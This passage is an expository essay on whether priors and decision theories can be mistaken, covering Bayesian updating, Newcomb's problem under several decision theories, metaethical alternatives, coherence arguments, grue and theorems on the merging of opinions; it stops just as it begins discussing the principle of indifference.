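# Can a Prior or a Decision Theory Be Mistaken? Rational Facts, Moral Facts and the Choice Between Them

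## What it would mean for a prior or a decision theory to be mistaken

Philosophers, statisticians and economists often model a rational agent as having degrees of belief, which measure how likely it takes each possibility to be, and values, which measure how good it takes each outcome to be. A decision theory is a rule that turns these beliefs and values into choices. The degrees of belief change as evidence comes in, starting from the agent's prior, which is the probability it gives every hypothesis before it takes any evidence into account. Evidence can show that a belief formed along the way was wrong, but it is much less clear whether anything can show that the prior or the decision theory was wrong. If there are facts about which prior an agent ought to have, there may also be facts about what it ought to value.

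Suppose Ruth and Omar both know that a coin is either fair or weighted to land heads only 30% of the time. Ruth starts out 90% confident that it is fair, and Omar 50%. (Real people's starting confidence would reflect their past experience with coins, but suppose theirs doesn't.) They watch three tosses together, and all three land tails. Neither makes an error in reasoning, and afterwards Ruth is 77% confident that the coin is fair and Omar 27%. Must one of them be wrong?

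The coin is either fair or it isn't, so one of the two people is mistaken in the sense of leaning toward a falsehood. But that may only be bad luck. The harder question is whether one of them has made a mistake given what they both know.

### Updating and expected utility

The probabilities in this example are subjective, meaning that they describe a person's beliefs. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science distinguishes them from objective chances with a similar case. If a coin lands heads 30% of the time and Mary believes it is fair, the coin's chance of heads is 0.3 and Mary's subjective probability of heads is 0.5.

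The standard rule for changing subjective probabilities is conditionalization. As Greaves and Wallace state it in a paper in the journal *Mind*, the agent's new probability after learning something should equal her old probability conditional on it. The probability of a hypothesis H conditional on evidence E is P(H & E) / P(E), provided P(E) is not zero, and from that definition Bayes' rule follows:

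P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Let H be "the coin is fair" and E be the three tails. A fair coin gives three tails with probability 0.5³ = 0.125, and the weighted coin with probability 0.7³ = 0.343. For Ruth, the top of the fraction is 0.125 × 0.9 = 0.1125. The bottom adds 0.343 × 0.1 for the weighted coin, which makes 0.1468. Her new probability that the coin is fair is therefore 0.77. Omar does the same calculation with 0.5 in place of both 0.9 and 0.1 and gets 0.27.

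In terms of odds, Ruth began at 9 to 1 in favor of a fair coin and Omar at 1 to 1. Three tails multiply both sets of odds by the same factor, 0.125 / 0.343, or about 0.36, so Ruth's odds are still nine times Omar's after the tosses. Their remaining disagreement comes entirely from their priors. More tosses would push both of them toward the truth, but if they have to bet now, how they bet depends on their priors. Philosophers call the question of which priors are acceptable the problem of the priors, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* lists it among the matters on which Bayesians disagree. Conditionalization is also open to challenge, and Greaves and Wallace ask what justifies the claim that rationality requires it.

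Choosing between bets requires utilities as well as beliefs. Utilities are numbers that represent how much the agent values each outcome. The expected utility of an option is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose someone offers Ruth and Omar a ticket for $5 that pays $10 if the coin is fair, and both value money in proportion to its amount. Ruth's expected gain from buying it is about $2.70 (0.77 × $10 − $5), while Omar's expected loss is about $2.30 (0.27 × $10 − $5). She buys and he declines, even though they want the same thing and use the same rule for choosing.

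### Four decision theories and Newcomb's problem

Agents can also disagree about the rule. The ticket hides the difficulty, because buying it makes no difference to how likely the coin is to be fair. Often an act does make a difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* has a student who reasons that if he is going to pass his exam then studying is wasted effort, and if he is going to fail then studying is wasted effort too, so he shouldn't study. What he overlooks is that studying makes passing more likely. The formula therefore has to use the probability of each state *if* the agent performs the act:

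EU(A) = the sum, over all states S, of P(S if A) × U(A & S)

One natural reading of "if" here is as conditional probability, or how likely S is given that the agent does A. But this probability reflects any evidence that A provides about S, even when A has no influence on S. For example, when a coin of unknown bias lands heads, that is evidence that the next toss will also land heads, though the first toss doesn't affect the second.

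The two readings lead to opposite choices in Newcomb's problem. Robert Nozick published the problem in 1969, and *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) describes the following version. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing, and may take either the opaque box alone or both boxes. A predictor who is right in 99% of similar cases has already predicted the agent's choice and left. She put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if she predicted that the agent would take that box alone.

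| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Evidential decision theory (EDT) tells the agent to choose the option that would be the best news, that is, the one with the highest expected utility conditional on choosing it. Taking one box is good evidence that the box is full:

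- one box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

So EDT recommends one box.

Under causal decision theory (CDT), the agent should choose the option whose causal effects have the highest expected utility. Let p be her probability that the opaque box is full. Her choice cannot alter what is in it, so p is the same whichever option she considers. Taking only the opaque box is worth p × $1,000,000, and taking both boxes is worth p × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Taking both is therefore worth $1,000 more, whatever p is and whatever the opaque box contains.

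This conflict arises even when the predictor is far less than 99% accurate. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) calculates that with an accuracy of R, EDT favors one box when R × 1,000,000 is greater than 1,000 + (1 − R) × 1,000,000, which means whenever R is above 0.5005. CDT favors both boxes at any R. Neal, who defends CDT, thinks taking both is right in any version of the problem that someone could build today.

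He also insists that the predictor's accuracy must hold for the agent given everything she knows about herself. He discusses a story in which an oracle asks a contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. The contestant knows that such students nearly always take both boxes, so she can work out that the opaque box is empty before she chooses. Defenders of EDT and CDT mostly agree that she should then take both. The theories recommend different choices only when her own choice would still give her new information about what is in the box.

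Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory (FDT) tells the agent to choose as if she were fixing the output of her decision procedure wherever someone runs or predicts it. They compare the agent and an accurate predictor to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe. The calculators exchange no signals, but it makes no sense to imagine only one of them giving a different answer to 6288 + 1048. An FDT agent who imagines taking both boxes therefore also imagines that the predictor foresaw it. She calculates the same expected payoffs as an EDT agent, $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for both, and takes one box.

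The smoking lesion problem shows how FDT differs from EDT. In this problem, a lesion makes people love smoking and separately causes cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. EDT in its simple form recommends not smoking, because smoking would be evidence of the lesion. CDT recommends smoking, because abstaining prevents nothing. FDT agrees with CDT, because a lesion, unlike a predictor, contains no model of how the agent decides. This reasoning relies on FDT's notion of dependence, which is the theory's weak spot. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no general method for determining what depends on a decision procedure in the required sense, and they call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

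Wei Dai (2009) introduced updateless decision theory (UDT) in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The forum's reference entry, *Updateless Decision Theory*, defines the best agent as the one whose policy is best according to its prior. A policy assigns an action to every possible observation. EDT and CDT instead pick the act that is best according to the agent's updated beliefs. A case called counterfactual mugging shows the difference. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, he pays her $10,000, but only if he predicts that she would have paid on heads. The coin lands heads. Should she pay?

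An agent who has updated on heads sees only a loss of $100 from paying, and as the case is usually set up, she should refuse under both CDT and EDT. Dai has the agent compare policies instead. Suppose she starts with $100 and the predictor is accurate. If her policy is to pay, she ends up with nothing on heads and $10,100 on tails, an average of $5,050. If her policy is to refuse, she keeps her $100 either way. A UDT agent therefore pays, even after seeing the coin come up heads.

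In everyday cases there is no difference. In Dai's other example, an agent has to predict each draw from an urn that starts with five red and five white balls. The policy with the best average score is to predict from the proportion of each color still in the urn, which an agent who conditionalizes would do anyway. But in a case like the mugging, the prior still affects a UDT agent's choice after the agent has seen how the coin landed. So if priors can be mistaken, a mistaken one is a greater risk for a UDT agent than for an agent who conditionalizes.

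### Four senses of "mistaken"

Ruth and Omar have different priors. A one-boxer and a two-boxer may agree about every fact of their situation and about what they want, and still disagree about what to do. Calling any of these people mistaken could mean several things, and much of the argument about the subject depends on which meaning people have in mind.

Calling a prior or a decision theory mistaken might mean that it is incoherent. Someone who gives rain tomorrow a probability of 60% and no rain a probability of 60% has violated the axioms of probability. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to water and water to tea has preferences that cannot all fit into one ranking. But Ruth's and Omar's probabilities both satisfy the axioms. Coherence doesn't obviously settle Newcomb's problem either, because both EDT and CDT have representation theorems. Such a theorem shows that if an agent's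 preferences satisfy certain conditions, she chooses as though she were maximizing expected utility for some set of probabilities and utilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one for EDT, by Richard Jeffrey, and one for CDT, by Brad Armendt. A third, by James Joyce, yields either theory, depending on how one interprets the probabilities in the formula, so its conditions can't show which theory is correct.

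An agent can also fail by her own standards, and the usual example is an agent who follows CDT in Newcomb's problem. Before the predictor has looked at her, she would choose to bind herself to take one box, since doing so would cause the predictor to fill it. Yudkowsky and Soares say that CDT therefore recommends that an agent stop using CDT in future problems of this kind, and they think a correct decision theory would recommend its own use. Some causal decision theorists, including Joyce, accept this description but deny that it counts against CDT. They think it can be rational to want to become the sort of person who takes one box, and still rational to take both once the prediction has been made.

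"Mistaken" might also mean that the prior or the rule leads to bad results. Mary, who thinks the coin with a 30% chance of heads is fair, will accept an even $1 bet on heads and lose an average of 40 cents per bet. In Newcomb's problem, two-boxers typically leave with $1,000 and one-boxers with $1,000,000, though causal decision theorists reply that the problem rewards irrationality.

Results need careful handling, because a good choice can turn out badly. A poker player calls, on excellent grounds, and loses. Schroeder (2022), in *Rationality in Retrospect*, says that her call was rational but not correct: it made sense given the information she had, and it did not make sense given the cards. She would be right to do the same again on the same evidence. His other example is stranger. Amy may keep one of three envelopes. She knows that the first contains $1,000, that one of the other two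 contains $1,500, and that the remaining one is empty, but she can't tell which is which. If she divides her confidence evenly, either of the doubtful envelopes is worth $750 to her on average, so she should take the first. Yet she can prove in advance that taking the first is incorrect in Schroeder's sense, since the envelope with $1,500 is one of the others. Here the rational choice is one that Amy *knows* is not the best. (Schroeder goes on to reject the tempting idea that rationality is the standard for looking ahead and correctness the standard for looking back. He thinks it is the other way around. The distinction survives whichever way one assigns the roles.)

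A serious objection to a prior or a decision theory has to concern how it does on average, because one bad outcome doesn't show that it is mistaken. The objector then has to say which situations go into the average and how much weight each gets. An agent choosing such a rule in advance has to get those weights from her probabilities, which depend on her prior.

The strongest charge against a prior or decision theory is that it conflicts with a normative fact, a fact about what someone ought to believe, do or value that holds regardless of what anyone thinks. Suppose that Omar is coherent, approves of his own way of reasoning after long reflection, and wins his bets. Since he has passed these other tests, he is mistaken if and only if there is a normative fact that people should begin with more confidence in fair coins than he did.

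Like this kind of mistake, the first three raise philosophical problems. Arithmetic can show whether Omar's numbers add up, but not whether he *ought* to have numbers that add up. Similarly, one can establish that an agent fails the test of self-approval or of results and still ask why failing it is a fault. Someone who denies all normative facts can still call people incoherent, but she is only describing them.

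### Wei Dai's six alternatives

Normative realism is the view that there are normative facts that do not depend on anyone's attitudes. Normative anti-realists deny this. Error theorists hold that claims about what people ought to do or believe are attempts to state such facts, and that they are all false because there are no such facts. Expressivists hold that these claims express the speaker's attitudes rather than describe facts, so that "Omar ought to be more confident" is closer to an endorsement than to a report. Other anti-realists allow that the claim may be true, but only relative to some standpoint, such as Omar's own.

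A person can be a realist about some normative questions and an anti-realist about others, so a simple division between realists and anti-realists is too coarse for a debate about priors, decision theories and values together. Wei Dai's *Six Plausible Meta-Ethical Alternatives* gives a finer division, and the labels used here are his.

1. *Realist and internalist.* There are facts about what preferences one should have, just as there are facts about which prior and which decision theory one should use. Species that build civilizations on a galactic scale tend to discover all of these facts, so most intelligent beings come to want similar things.
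2. *Realist and externalist.* There are facts about what everyone should value. Most intelligent beings have a part of the mind that can discover these facts and find them motivating, but that part isn't fully in charge. They end up with shared moral values mixed with idiosyncratic ones.
3. *Relativist.* There are no facts about what everyone should value, but there are facts about the right way to turn emotions, drives, vague intuitions and circular preferences into a proper set of preferences.
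4. *Subjectivist.* There are no facts of that kind either. Still, each person who reflects on what she wants would settle on one answer, and she can reasonably call it her real values.
5. *Moral anti-realist.* Reflection doesn't settle. Where a person ends up may depend on whether she had a cup of coffee first, or on the order in which she came across the arguments. There are still facts about what is rational.
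6. *Normative anti-realist.* There are no normative facts at all, including facts about what is rational.

Dai uses "morality" here to mean what one should value, and leaves aside morality as a system of cooperation and compromise. He also puts aside most of the dispute between error theorists and expressivists about what moral words mean, because he doesn't see how it bears on the questions he cares about. As a result, people who use the words differently can be hard to place. Eliezer Yudkowsky, for instance, says that there are moral facts about what every intelligence should value, but that only humans are likely to discover them and be moved by them. Dai puts this view nearest to the relativist alternative, or perhaps the subjectivist one, even though it sounds like realism, because he reserves the phrase "moral facts" for facts that most intelligent beings could discover and find at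 least somewhat motivating.

A prior or a decision theory can be mistaken in the strongest sense on the first five alternatives, and nothing can be on the sixth. Values can be mistaken in that sense only on the first two. The relativist alternative falls in between, because no set of values is wrong for everyone, but a person can make mistakes in working out their own. Dai takes this possibility seriously because it would be strange if there were facts about what is rational but none about how to become rational.

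Even on the first five, we can't yet tell whether Ruth or Omar is mistaken, because realism implies only that there is a standard, not how strict it is. Facts about rational belief could rule out some priors and still allow a wide range of others, including both 90% and 50%.

Dai illustrates the sixth alternative with the claims that no decision theory does better than every other in every situation, and that there is no obvious or widely accepted way to determine which one wins overall. The first claim would be weak as an argument, because there can be better and worse ways to play poker even though a rational player does not beat every reckless one on every hand. The lack of an agreed test is more troubling. Neal counts fifty-seven years of argument over Newcomb's problem without a consensus. But people can fail to agree on a question that has an answer, so the lack of consensus is at most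 some evidence that this question has none.

The list doesn't include a position on which there are facts about what to value but none about what is rational. The unresolved disagreement is over the third, fourth and fifth alternatives, on which there are facts about rationality but none about what everyone should value. Anyone who infers moral facts from facts about rationality has to show that these three positions are unstable.

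## What coherence and evidence can correct in a prior

Subjective Bayesians would say that neither Ruth nor Omar has done anything wrong. They hold that an agent's degrees of belief must obey the axioms of probability, but that her prior is otherwise up to her. The view comes from the philosopher Frank Ramsey, the mathematician Bruno de Finetti and the statistician Leonard Savage. Savage proved a representation theorem from axioms about preferences among bets, and those axioms barely constrain which probabilities the agent has.

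In *Truth and Probability*, Ramsey (1931) wanted more than coherence. He separated a "lesser logic" of consistency from a "larger logic" of truth, in which we judge habits of inductive reasoning by how often they lead to true opinions. Strict subjectivists require only that priors be consistent. When critics complain that this lets people believe almost anything, the usual answer is that evidence will correct them. We therefore need to examine how much coherence rules out and how much evidence can repair afterwards.

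### Sure losses and accuracy

Suppose the person who gives rain tomorrow a probability of 60% and no rain a probability of 60% uses those probabilities to decide what prices are fair for bets. She would then pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and another 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it doesn't. A bookmaker sells her both for $1.20. Exactly one pays out, so she loses 20 cents whatever the weather. If she had given each possibility 40% instead, the bookmaker would buy both tickets from her for 80 cents and collect $1.

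A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a loss. Anyone whose probabilities violate the axioms is vulnerable to one. Satisfying the axioms prevents this, at least if we consider only finitely many bets at a time.

A rain ticket and a no-rain ticket together are worth exactly $1, but she values them at $1.20 because they came separately. That looks like a defect in her attitudes. Refusing to bet would spare her the loss, but it wouldn't change how she values the tickets. Still, this looks like a defect in how she values tickets, and one might want to know what is wrong with her *beliefs*. In *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism*, Joyce (1998) thinks the Dutch book argument is too practical to answer that, and offers an argument from accuracy.

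One common way to measure how far someone's degrees of belief are from the truth is to give each true proposition the value 1 and each false one the value 0, then add up the squared differences between those values and the degrees of belief. Suppose someone is 60% confident that it will rain and 60% confident that it will stay dry. If it rains, she scores (1 − 0.6)² + (0 − 0.6)² = 0.52, where lower is better. If it stays dry, she also scores 0.52. Had she given each possibility 50%, she would have scored 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 either way, so she could have been closer to the truth without knowing anything more about the weather.

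Joyce generalizes this, arguing that for every incoherent set of degrees of belief, some coherent set is closer to the truth however things turn out. To conclude that the incoherent person is irrational, we also need the premise that it is irrational to hold one set of beliefs when another is sure to be closer to the truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Probabilism* describes this premise as an epistemic version of a dominance principle for choices.

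The result depends on what counts as a reasonable measure of distance from the truth. Joyce laid down six axioms for such measures, but Maher argues in *Joyce's Argument for Probabilism* that two of them are implausible and that the argument fails without them. Accuracy may also involve more than degrees of belief. According to *Accuracy and the credence-belief connection*, the argument succeeds if people have only degrees of belief, but has a gap if they also have outright beliefs, as many philosophers think they do.

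Even if we set those objections aside, the argument doesn't rule out Ruth's prior or Omar's. Before the tosses, Ruth is 90% confident that the coin is fair and 10% confident that it is weighted. She scores 0.02 if it is fair and 1.62 if it is weighted. Omar, at 50% and 50%, scores 0.50 either way. Ruth does better if the coin is fair and Omar does better if it isn't, so neither dominates the other. Each also expects their own numbers to score best, because each calculates the expectation from those numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* calls the requirement to obey the probability axioms "relatively weak and undemanding", and anyone who wants stricter rules has to argue for them separately.

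### Counterinductive priors

Learning shows how little coherence requires. A coherent agent could be certain that ten draws from an urn will produce exactly five black balls and five white ones, and think every order equally likely. She first gives black a probability of 1/2. After one black ball, four of the remaining nine draws must be black, so she lowers it to 4/9. After four black balls in a row, only one of the remaining six can be black, so her probability is 1/6.

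This is good reasoning if she has counted the balls, but the axioms don't require her to have counted them. Suppose she applies the same prior to the first ten patients who take a new drug, with no evidence that exactly five will recover. After the first four recover, she thinks the fifth has a one in six chance of recovering. An agent who began by treating every recovery rate as equally likely would put the chance at five in six. Both agents are coherent, so no Dutch book works against either, and no alternative set of credences is sure to be more accurate than either agent's.

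A prior like hers is counterinductive, meaning that when she sees something happen, she considers it less likely to happen next time. Under two assumptions that often seem harmless, a coherent agent cannot keep learning this way forever.

The first assumption is that order doesn't matter, so any two sequences with the same number of black and white balls are equally probable. De Finetti called such sequences exchangeable. The urn prior satisfies this assumption. The second is that the sequence could continue forever and order still wouldn't matter. The urn prior fails this one because it relies on the supply of balls running out. With a larger supply, drawing a black ball does less to lower the probability that the next is black. If the agent is certain that half of a thousand draws will be black, one black ball lowers that probability only from 1/2 to 499/999.

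In an endless sequence the effect disappears altogether. By de Finetti's theorem, which QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* mentions in its discussion of coin tosses, an agent with an exchangeable prior over an endless sequence must predict as though she were watching tosses of a coin with a fixed but unknown bias. Call the bias toward black p, and write E[p] for its average value according to her prior. Her probability that the first ball is black is E[p], and her probability that the first two are both black is E[p²]. So:

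P(second black | first black) = E[p²] / E[p]

The variance of p is E[p²] − E[p]², which can't be negative, so E[p²] is at least E[p]². The fraction E[p²] / E[p] is therefore at least E[p], which means that seeing black never lowers the probability of black. For example, if she thinks p is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8, her probability of black starts at 0.5 and rises to 0.34 / 0.5 = 0.68 after one black ball. The same reasoning applies after any run of observations, because the rest of the sequence is still infinite and exchangeable.

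This result does little to establish a requirement to learn from experience, since it is compatible with the probability never changing. Someone who is certain that a coin is fair will still give heads a probability of 1/2 after a thousand heads in a row. More importantly, exchangeability is not an axiom of probability. An agent can be certain that each outcome will differ from the previous one with probability 0.9. That is a sensible view of alternating night shifts. Someone who held the same view about whether bread will nourish her would be just as coherent, and each time bread nourished her, she would expect it not to the next time.

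### Grue

Even exchangeability can support strange predictions, depending on how one describes the observations. The philosopher Nelson Goodman illustrated this with the invented word *grue*. An emerald is grue if it is green and first examined before 2050, or if it is blue and not examined before 2050. Every emerald examined so far has been green, and therefore also grue. But if all emeralds are grue, those first examined in 2050 will be blue rather than green.

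Suppose an agent gives "all emeralds are green" a probability of 1% and "all emeralds are grue" a probability of 9%. The remaining 90% goes to hypotheses on which emeralds found before 2050 come in several colors. She then sees many emeralds, all green. The mixed-color hypotheses become very improbable, but the green and grue hypotheses both predicted every observation with certainty, so their odds stay at 1 to 9. By the end of 2049 she is about 90% confident that emeralds first examined after that will be blue.

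She has, in one sense, learned from experience, because her confidence that all emeralds are grue has risen from 9% to 90%. Her prior could even be exchangeable over the outcomes "grue" and "not grue", in which case the result about endless sequences guarantees that seeing a grue emerald never makes the next one less likely to be grue. But from 2050 on, a grue emerald is a blue one.

Whether a word's definition mentions a date depends on which words we start with, which was Goodman's answer to the complaint that "grue" is gerrymandered. Let *bleen* mean blue if first examined before 2050 and otherwise green. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" could define "green" as grue if first examined before 2050 and otherwise bleen, so for them "green" would be the word with a date in its definition. Almost everyone thinks that "green" is nevertheless the better word for making predictions.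 They may well be right (a preference for simpler hypotheses is one popular explanation), but coherence isn't the reason, because the axioms of probability treat the two vocabularies alike.

### When evidence overrides the prior

Defenders of subjective Bayesianism can admit all of this and still say that it matters less than it seems, because evidence eventually outweighs the prior. Stewart and Nielsen (2018), in *Another Approach to Consensus and Maximally Informed Opinions with Increasing Evidence*, summarize the reply as the claim that initial subjectivity is only of passing importance.

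A coin of unknown bias shows the reply at its best. Statisticians often describe priors about such a coin with the Beta family. An agent with the prior Beta(a, b) who has seen k heads in n tosses gives heads on the next toss a probability of

(a + k) / (a + b + n)

In a Beta(a, b) prior, a and b work like counts of imaginary heads and tails. Lena starts with Beta(1, 1), which treats every bias as equally likely. Tom starts with Beta(1, 99), as though he had already seen one head and ninety-nine tails. They watch the same coin, which lands heads 70% of the time.

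| Evidence | Lena's probability of heads | Tom's probability of heads |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.500 | 0.010 |
| 70 heads in 100 tosses | 0.696 | 0.355 |
| 700 heads in 1,000 tosses | 0.700 | 0.637 |
| 7,000 heads in 10,000 tosses | 0.700 | 0.693 |

After a hundred tosses they would still take opposite sides of an even bet. After ten thousand, hardly any bet would divide them.

Evidence can also correct the believer in grue, as long as she gives "all emeralds are green" some probability. Suppose she gives it 1% and spreads the other 99% over an endless list of years in which new emeralds might turn blue. Each year that passes without a change rules out one year on the list. Because the probabilities on the list add up to only 99%, the total she originally gave to the remaining years eventually falls far below 1%, and she becomes nearly certain that emeralds will stay green.

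In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a general theorem of this kind. Suppose two agents conditionalize on the same endless stream of data, and their priors assign probability zero to exactly the same events. Then both are certain that their opinions will merge, in the sense that the largest gap between their probabilities for any future event, however complicated, shrinks toward zero. If Lena assigns probability zero to everything Tom does and to some other events as well, the theorem guarantees only that Lena is certain they will merge.

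The proof relies mainly on a ratio, the probability that Lena's prior gave to everything observed so far divided by the probability that Tom's prior gave it. Each new toss multiplies this ratio by Lena's current probability for the outcome divided by Tom's. Given the condition about impossible events, the ratio is certain to settle at some positive number. Once it has nearly settled, the multipliers must be close to 1, so Lena and Tom are making nearly the same predictions.

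"Certain" here means certain according to the agents' own priors, which matters even in a case as favorable as the coin. QuantEcon points out that if a coin has a bias of exactly 0.65, agents with Beta priors gave zero probability to its long-run frequency being 0.65. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the coin. Agents like Lena and Tom do come to agree about it, but a different result, the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, explains why.

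### Why merging doesn't settle which priors are acceptable

The theorem puts no limit on how long agreement takes. QuantEcon simulates two agents with priors Beta(1, 8) and Beta(8, 1) over eighty runs, drawing the coin's bias for each run from the first agent's prior. The largest gap between their probabilities for any future event averages 0.489 after 500 tosses and 0.299 after 2,000. These gaps cover events that can depend on the entire infinite sequence of future tosses, and the agents agree about the next toss much sooner. But some priors can delay even that agreement for an arbitrarily long time. Someone with the prior Beta(1, 999,999) agrees with Lena about what is possible, yet after 7,000 heads in 10,000 tosses she still puts the probability of heads on the next toss below 1%.

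Given enough evidence, any two suitable priors will lead to similar beliefs, but no finite amount of evidence is enough for every pair. A person only ever has finite evidence, so a theorem about what happens with infinite evidence doesn't answer the worry that a coherent agent could believe almost anything on the evidence we actually have.

Evidence can also increase disagreement before reducing it. QuantEcon gives an example with five possibilities, which we can think of as suspects. One detective thinks each is 20% likely to be guilty. Another has ruled out the first suspect, gives the next three 20% each and gives the fifth 40%. Their probabilities for any event differ by at most 20 percentage points. A witness is about to reveal whether the culprit is one of the first two suspects or one of the last three. If it is one of the first two, the second detective will be certain it's the second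 suspect, while the first detective will be at 50%, a gap of 50 points. If it is one of the last three, their largest disagreement will be about 17 points. Averaging over the two outcomes, the first detective expects their largest disagreement to be 30 points after the witness speaks. A later clue that identified the culprit would end the disagreement.

More basically, the condition about impossible events can fail, and then opinions may not merge at all. If one agent is certain that a coin lands heads 30% of the time and another is certain that it lands heads 75% of the time, their probabilities for heads will differ by 45 percentage points on every toss, forever. Each will attribute any surprising run to luck. Pomatto, Al-Najjar and Sandroni (2014), in *Merging and Testing Opinions*, show that the condition is essentially necessary as well as sufficient. Requiring everyone's prior to leave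 the same possibilities open would help, but that is a substantive restriction on priors that coherence doesn't supply.

Merging also concerns only what the agents will go on to observe. Belot (2013), in *Bayesian Orgulity*, imagines someone who learns only how a coin lands and has to work out both its bias and whether it is a nickel, a dime or a quarter. The tosses can reveal the bias, but if two people start with different opinions about the kind of coin and think it is unrelated to the bias, they will keep disagreeing about it, even though they can agree perfectly about all future tosses.

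Finally, the theorem assumes countable additivity, the rule that the probability of an endless list of mutually exclusive possibilities is the sum of their separate probabilities. The believer in grue who spread 99% over an endless list of years was relying on it. De Finetti rejected this rule because, as Howson (2024) explains in *Beyond finite additivity*, he thought it wrongly prohibits a fair lottery with a ticket for every whole number. If the tickets are equally likely, each must have probability zero, and the zeros don't add up to 1. Savage's axioms don't include the rule either, and Pomatto and colleagues show that people can satisfy those axioms, begin with compatible opinions and still disagree indefinitely. So two founders of subjective Bayesianism used notions of coherence too weak to guarantee the agreement their successors promised.

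### Belot's charge and Elga's reply

Belot thinks that if we keep countable additivity, the convergence theorems are an embarrassment to Bayesians, because they require agents to be certain of their own success even at tasks where failure is the typical outcome.

Belot's main example is an agent who sees an endless sequence of zeros and ones, one digit at a time, and has to judge whether the whole sequence is periodic, that is, whether it repeats some block of digits forever. Any finite string of digits could begin either a periodic sequence or a non-periodic one. Belot uses a weak standard of success. The agent succeeds if, from some point on, her probability that the sequence is periodic stays at or above one half when it is periodic and below one half when it isn't.

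We call her open-minded if, whatever digits she has seen so far, some further digits would bring her probability to at least one half and others would bring it below. If she is open-minded, we can show her digits that raise her probability to at least one half, then digits that lower it below one half. Her open-mindedness guarantees that we can repeat these two steps forever, so she never settles on an answer.

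Such sequences are typical in a standard topological sense. Imagine two players who build a sequence by taking turns to add a block of digits. A property is typical if the second player can make sure that the finished sequence has it, whatever the first player does. On every turn, the second player can add digits that make our agent change her mind twice, so she never settles on an answer. An agent who isn't open-minded also fails on infinitely many sequences, because at some point she makes up her mind for good while both answers are still possible.

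Belot objects that every countably additive prior gives its own failures a total probability of zero. He doesn't blame Bayesians for the failures themselves, since any other method for answering the question would face the same difficulty. But an ordinary person can pick the best method she can find for a hard problem and still think it might fail, whereas a Bayesian who says this about her prior is incoherent.

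She could avoid the worst of these failures by not being open-minded, but Belot finds that an odd demand. An astronomer may think that the motion of Saturn's moon Hyperion is probably chaotic but possibly periodic. Belot sees no reason why rationality should require her to believe that some finite set of observations would settle the matter, whatever came later. He also raises a problem that affects open-minded and closed-minded agents alike. Every Bayesian weather forecaster is certain that her probabilities for snow will match the long-run frequencies in a particular sense, but for typical sequences of weather they don't match.

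Adam Elga replied in 2016 by giving up countable additivity, which makes room for doubt. For example, an agent might give a probability of 1/2 to all emeralds in an endless series being green, and 1/2 to there being a first blue one somewhere. She gives each position a probability of zero of holding the first blue emerald, like a ticket in de Finetti's lottery. Seeing a million green emeralds eliminates a million positions, but their total probability was zero, so her probability that all the emeralds are green is still 1/2. If they are all green, it will stay at 1/2 forever. She knew this in advance, so she was never certain that she would find the truth.

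Elga's reply shows that Belot's charge isn't an objection to Bayesianism as such, since de Finetti and others already had reasons to reject countable additivity. But *Deceptive Credences* (2020) argues that the modest priors proposed by Elga, and later by Nielsen and Stewart, can lead an agent to become certain of a falsehood, which is worse than endless doubt.

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he picks a whole number by a method that gives 1 a probability of 1/2, 2 a probability of 1/4, 3 a probability of 1/8 and so on. If it lands tails, he picks a number by de Finetti's lottery. He tells the agent the number but not how the coin landed. Whatever the number is, it had some chance of being picked on heads and zero chance on tails, so she becomes certain of heads. Before she hears the number, she can work out that this will happen, yet she still thinks tails just as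 likely as heads, which is hard to accept.

Other replies challenge Belot's standard of what is typical. Kadane, Schervish and colleagues, in *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences*, argue that it is self-defeating because meeting it requires extreme opinions about long-run frequencies. In the two-player game, the second player can add enough ones on one turn to make them 99% of the sequence, and enough zeros on the next to bring the share of ones below 1%. The share of ones in a typical sequence therefore never settles. An agent who gave typical sequences a probability close to 1 would have to be almost certain, before tossing a coin, that the frequency of heads will swing back and forth forever, which hardly seems modest.

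*Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds* recommends thinking about learning from very many observations rather than infinitely many, and says this largely defuses the problem. *Pride and Probability* finds that success is typical, even in the topological sense, for several natural classes of problem, though every sufficiently complex class contains problems for which success isn't typical.

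I think these replies clear Bayesians of arrogance in most ordinary inquiries. But they don't remove a simpler lesson of Belot's argument, which is that an agent's certainty that she will reach the truth comes from her prior, and so can't be a reason to think that the prior was a good one. The believer in grue has the same certainty, if her prior is countably additive, and so does someone who is certain that a fair coin lands heads 30% of the time.

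### What each test detects

On the last day of 2049, the believer in grue is 90% confident that tomorrow's emeralds will be blue. A Dutch book or an accuracy calculation would reveal a mistake only if her degrees of belief conflicted with one another, and they don't. When someone digs up a green emerald the next morning, she conditionalizes and drops the grue hypothesis at once.

The emerald shows that she favored a false hypothesis, but not that she was irrational to favor it the day before, just as the other players' cards don't show that Schroeder's poker player was irrational to call. Her critics think they could have faulted her in 2049, or even before she had seen any emeralds. To do that, they need a rule for how much weight "green" and "grue" should get at the start, and they can't get that rule from coherence or from the emeralds.

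## Proposed rules for finding the one correct prior

The oldest such rule is the principle of indifference. If an agent has no more reason to expect one of n possibilities than any other, she should give each a probability of 1/n. For the coin that is either fair or weighted to land heads 30% of the time, the rule favors Omar's prior of 50% over Ruth's prior of 90%.

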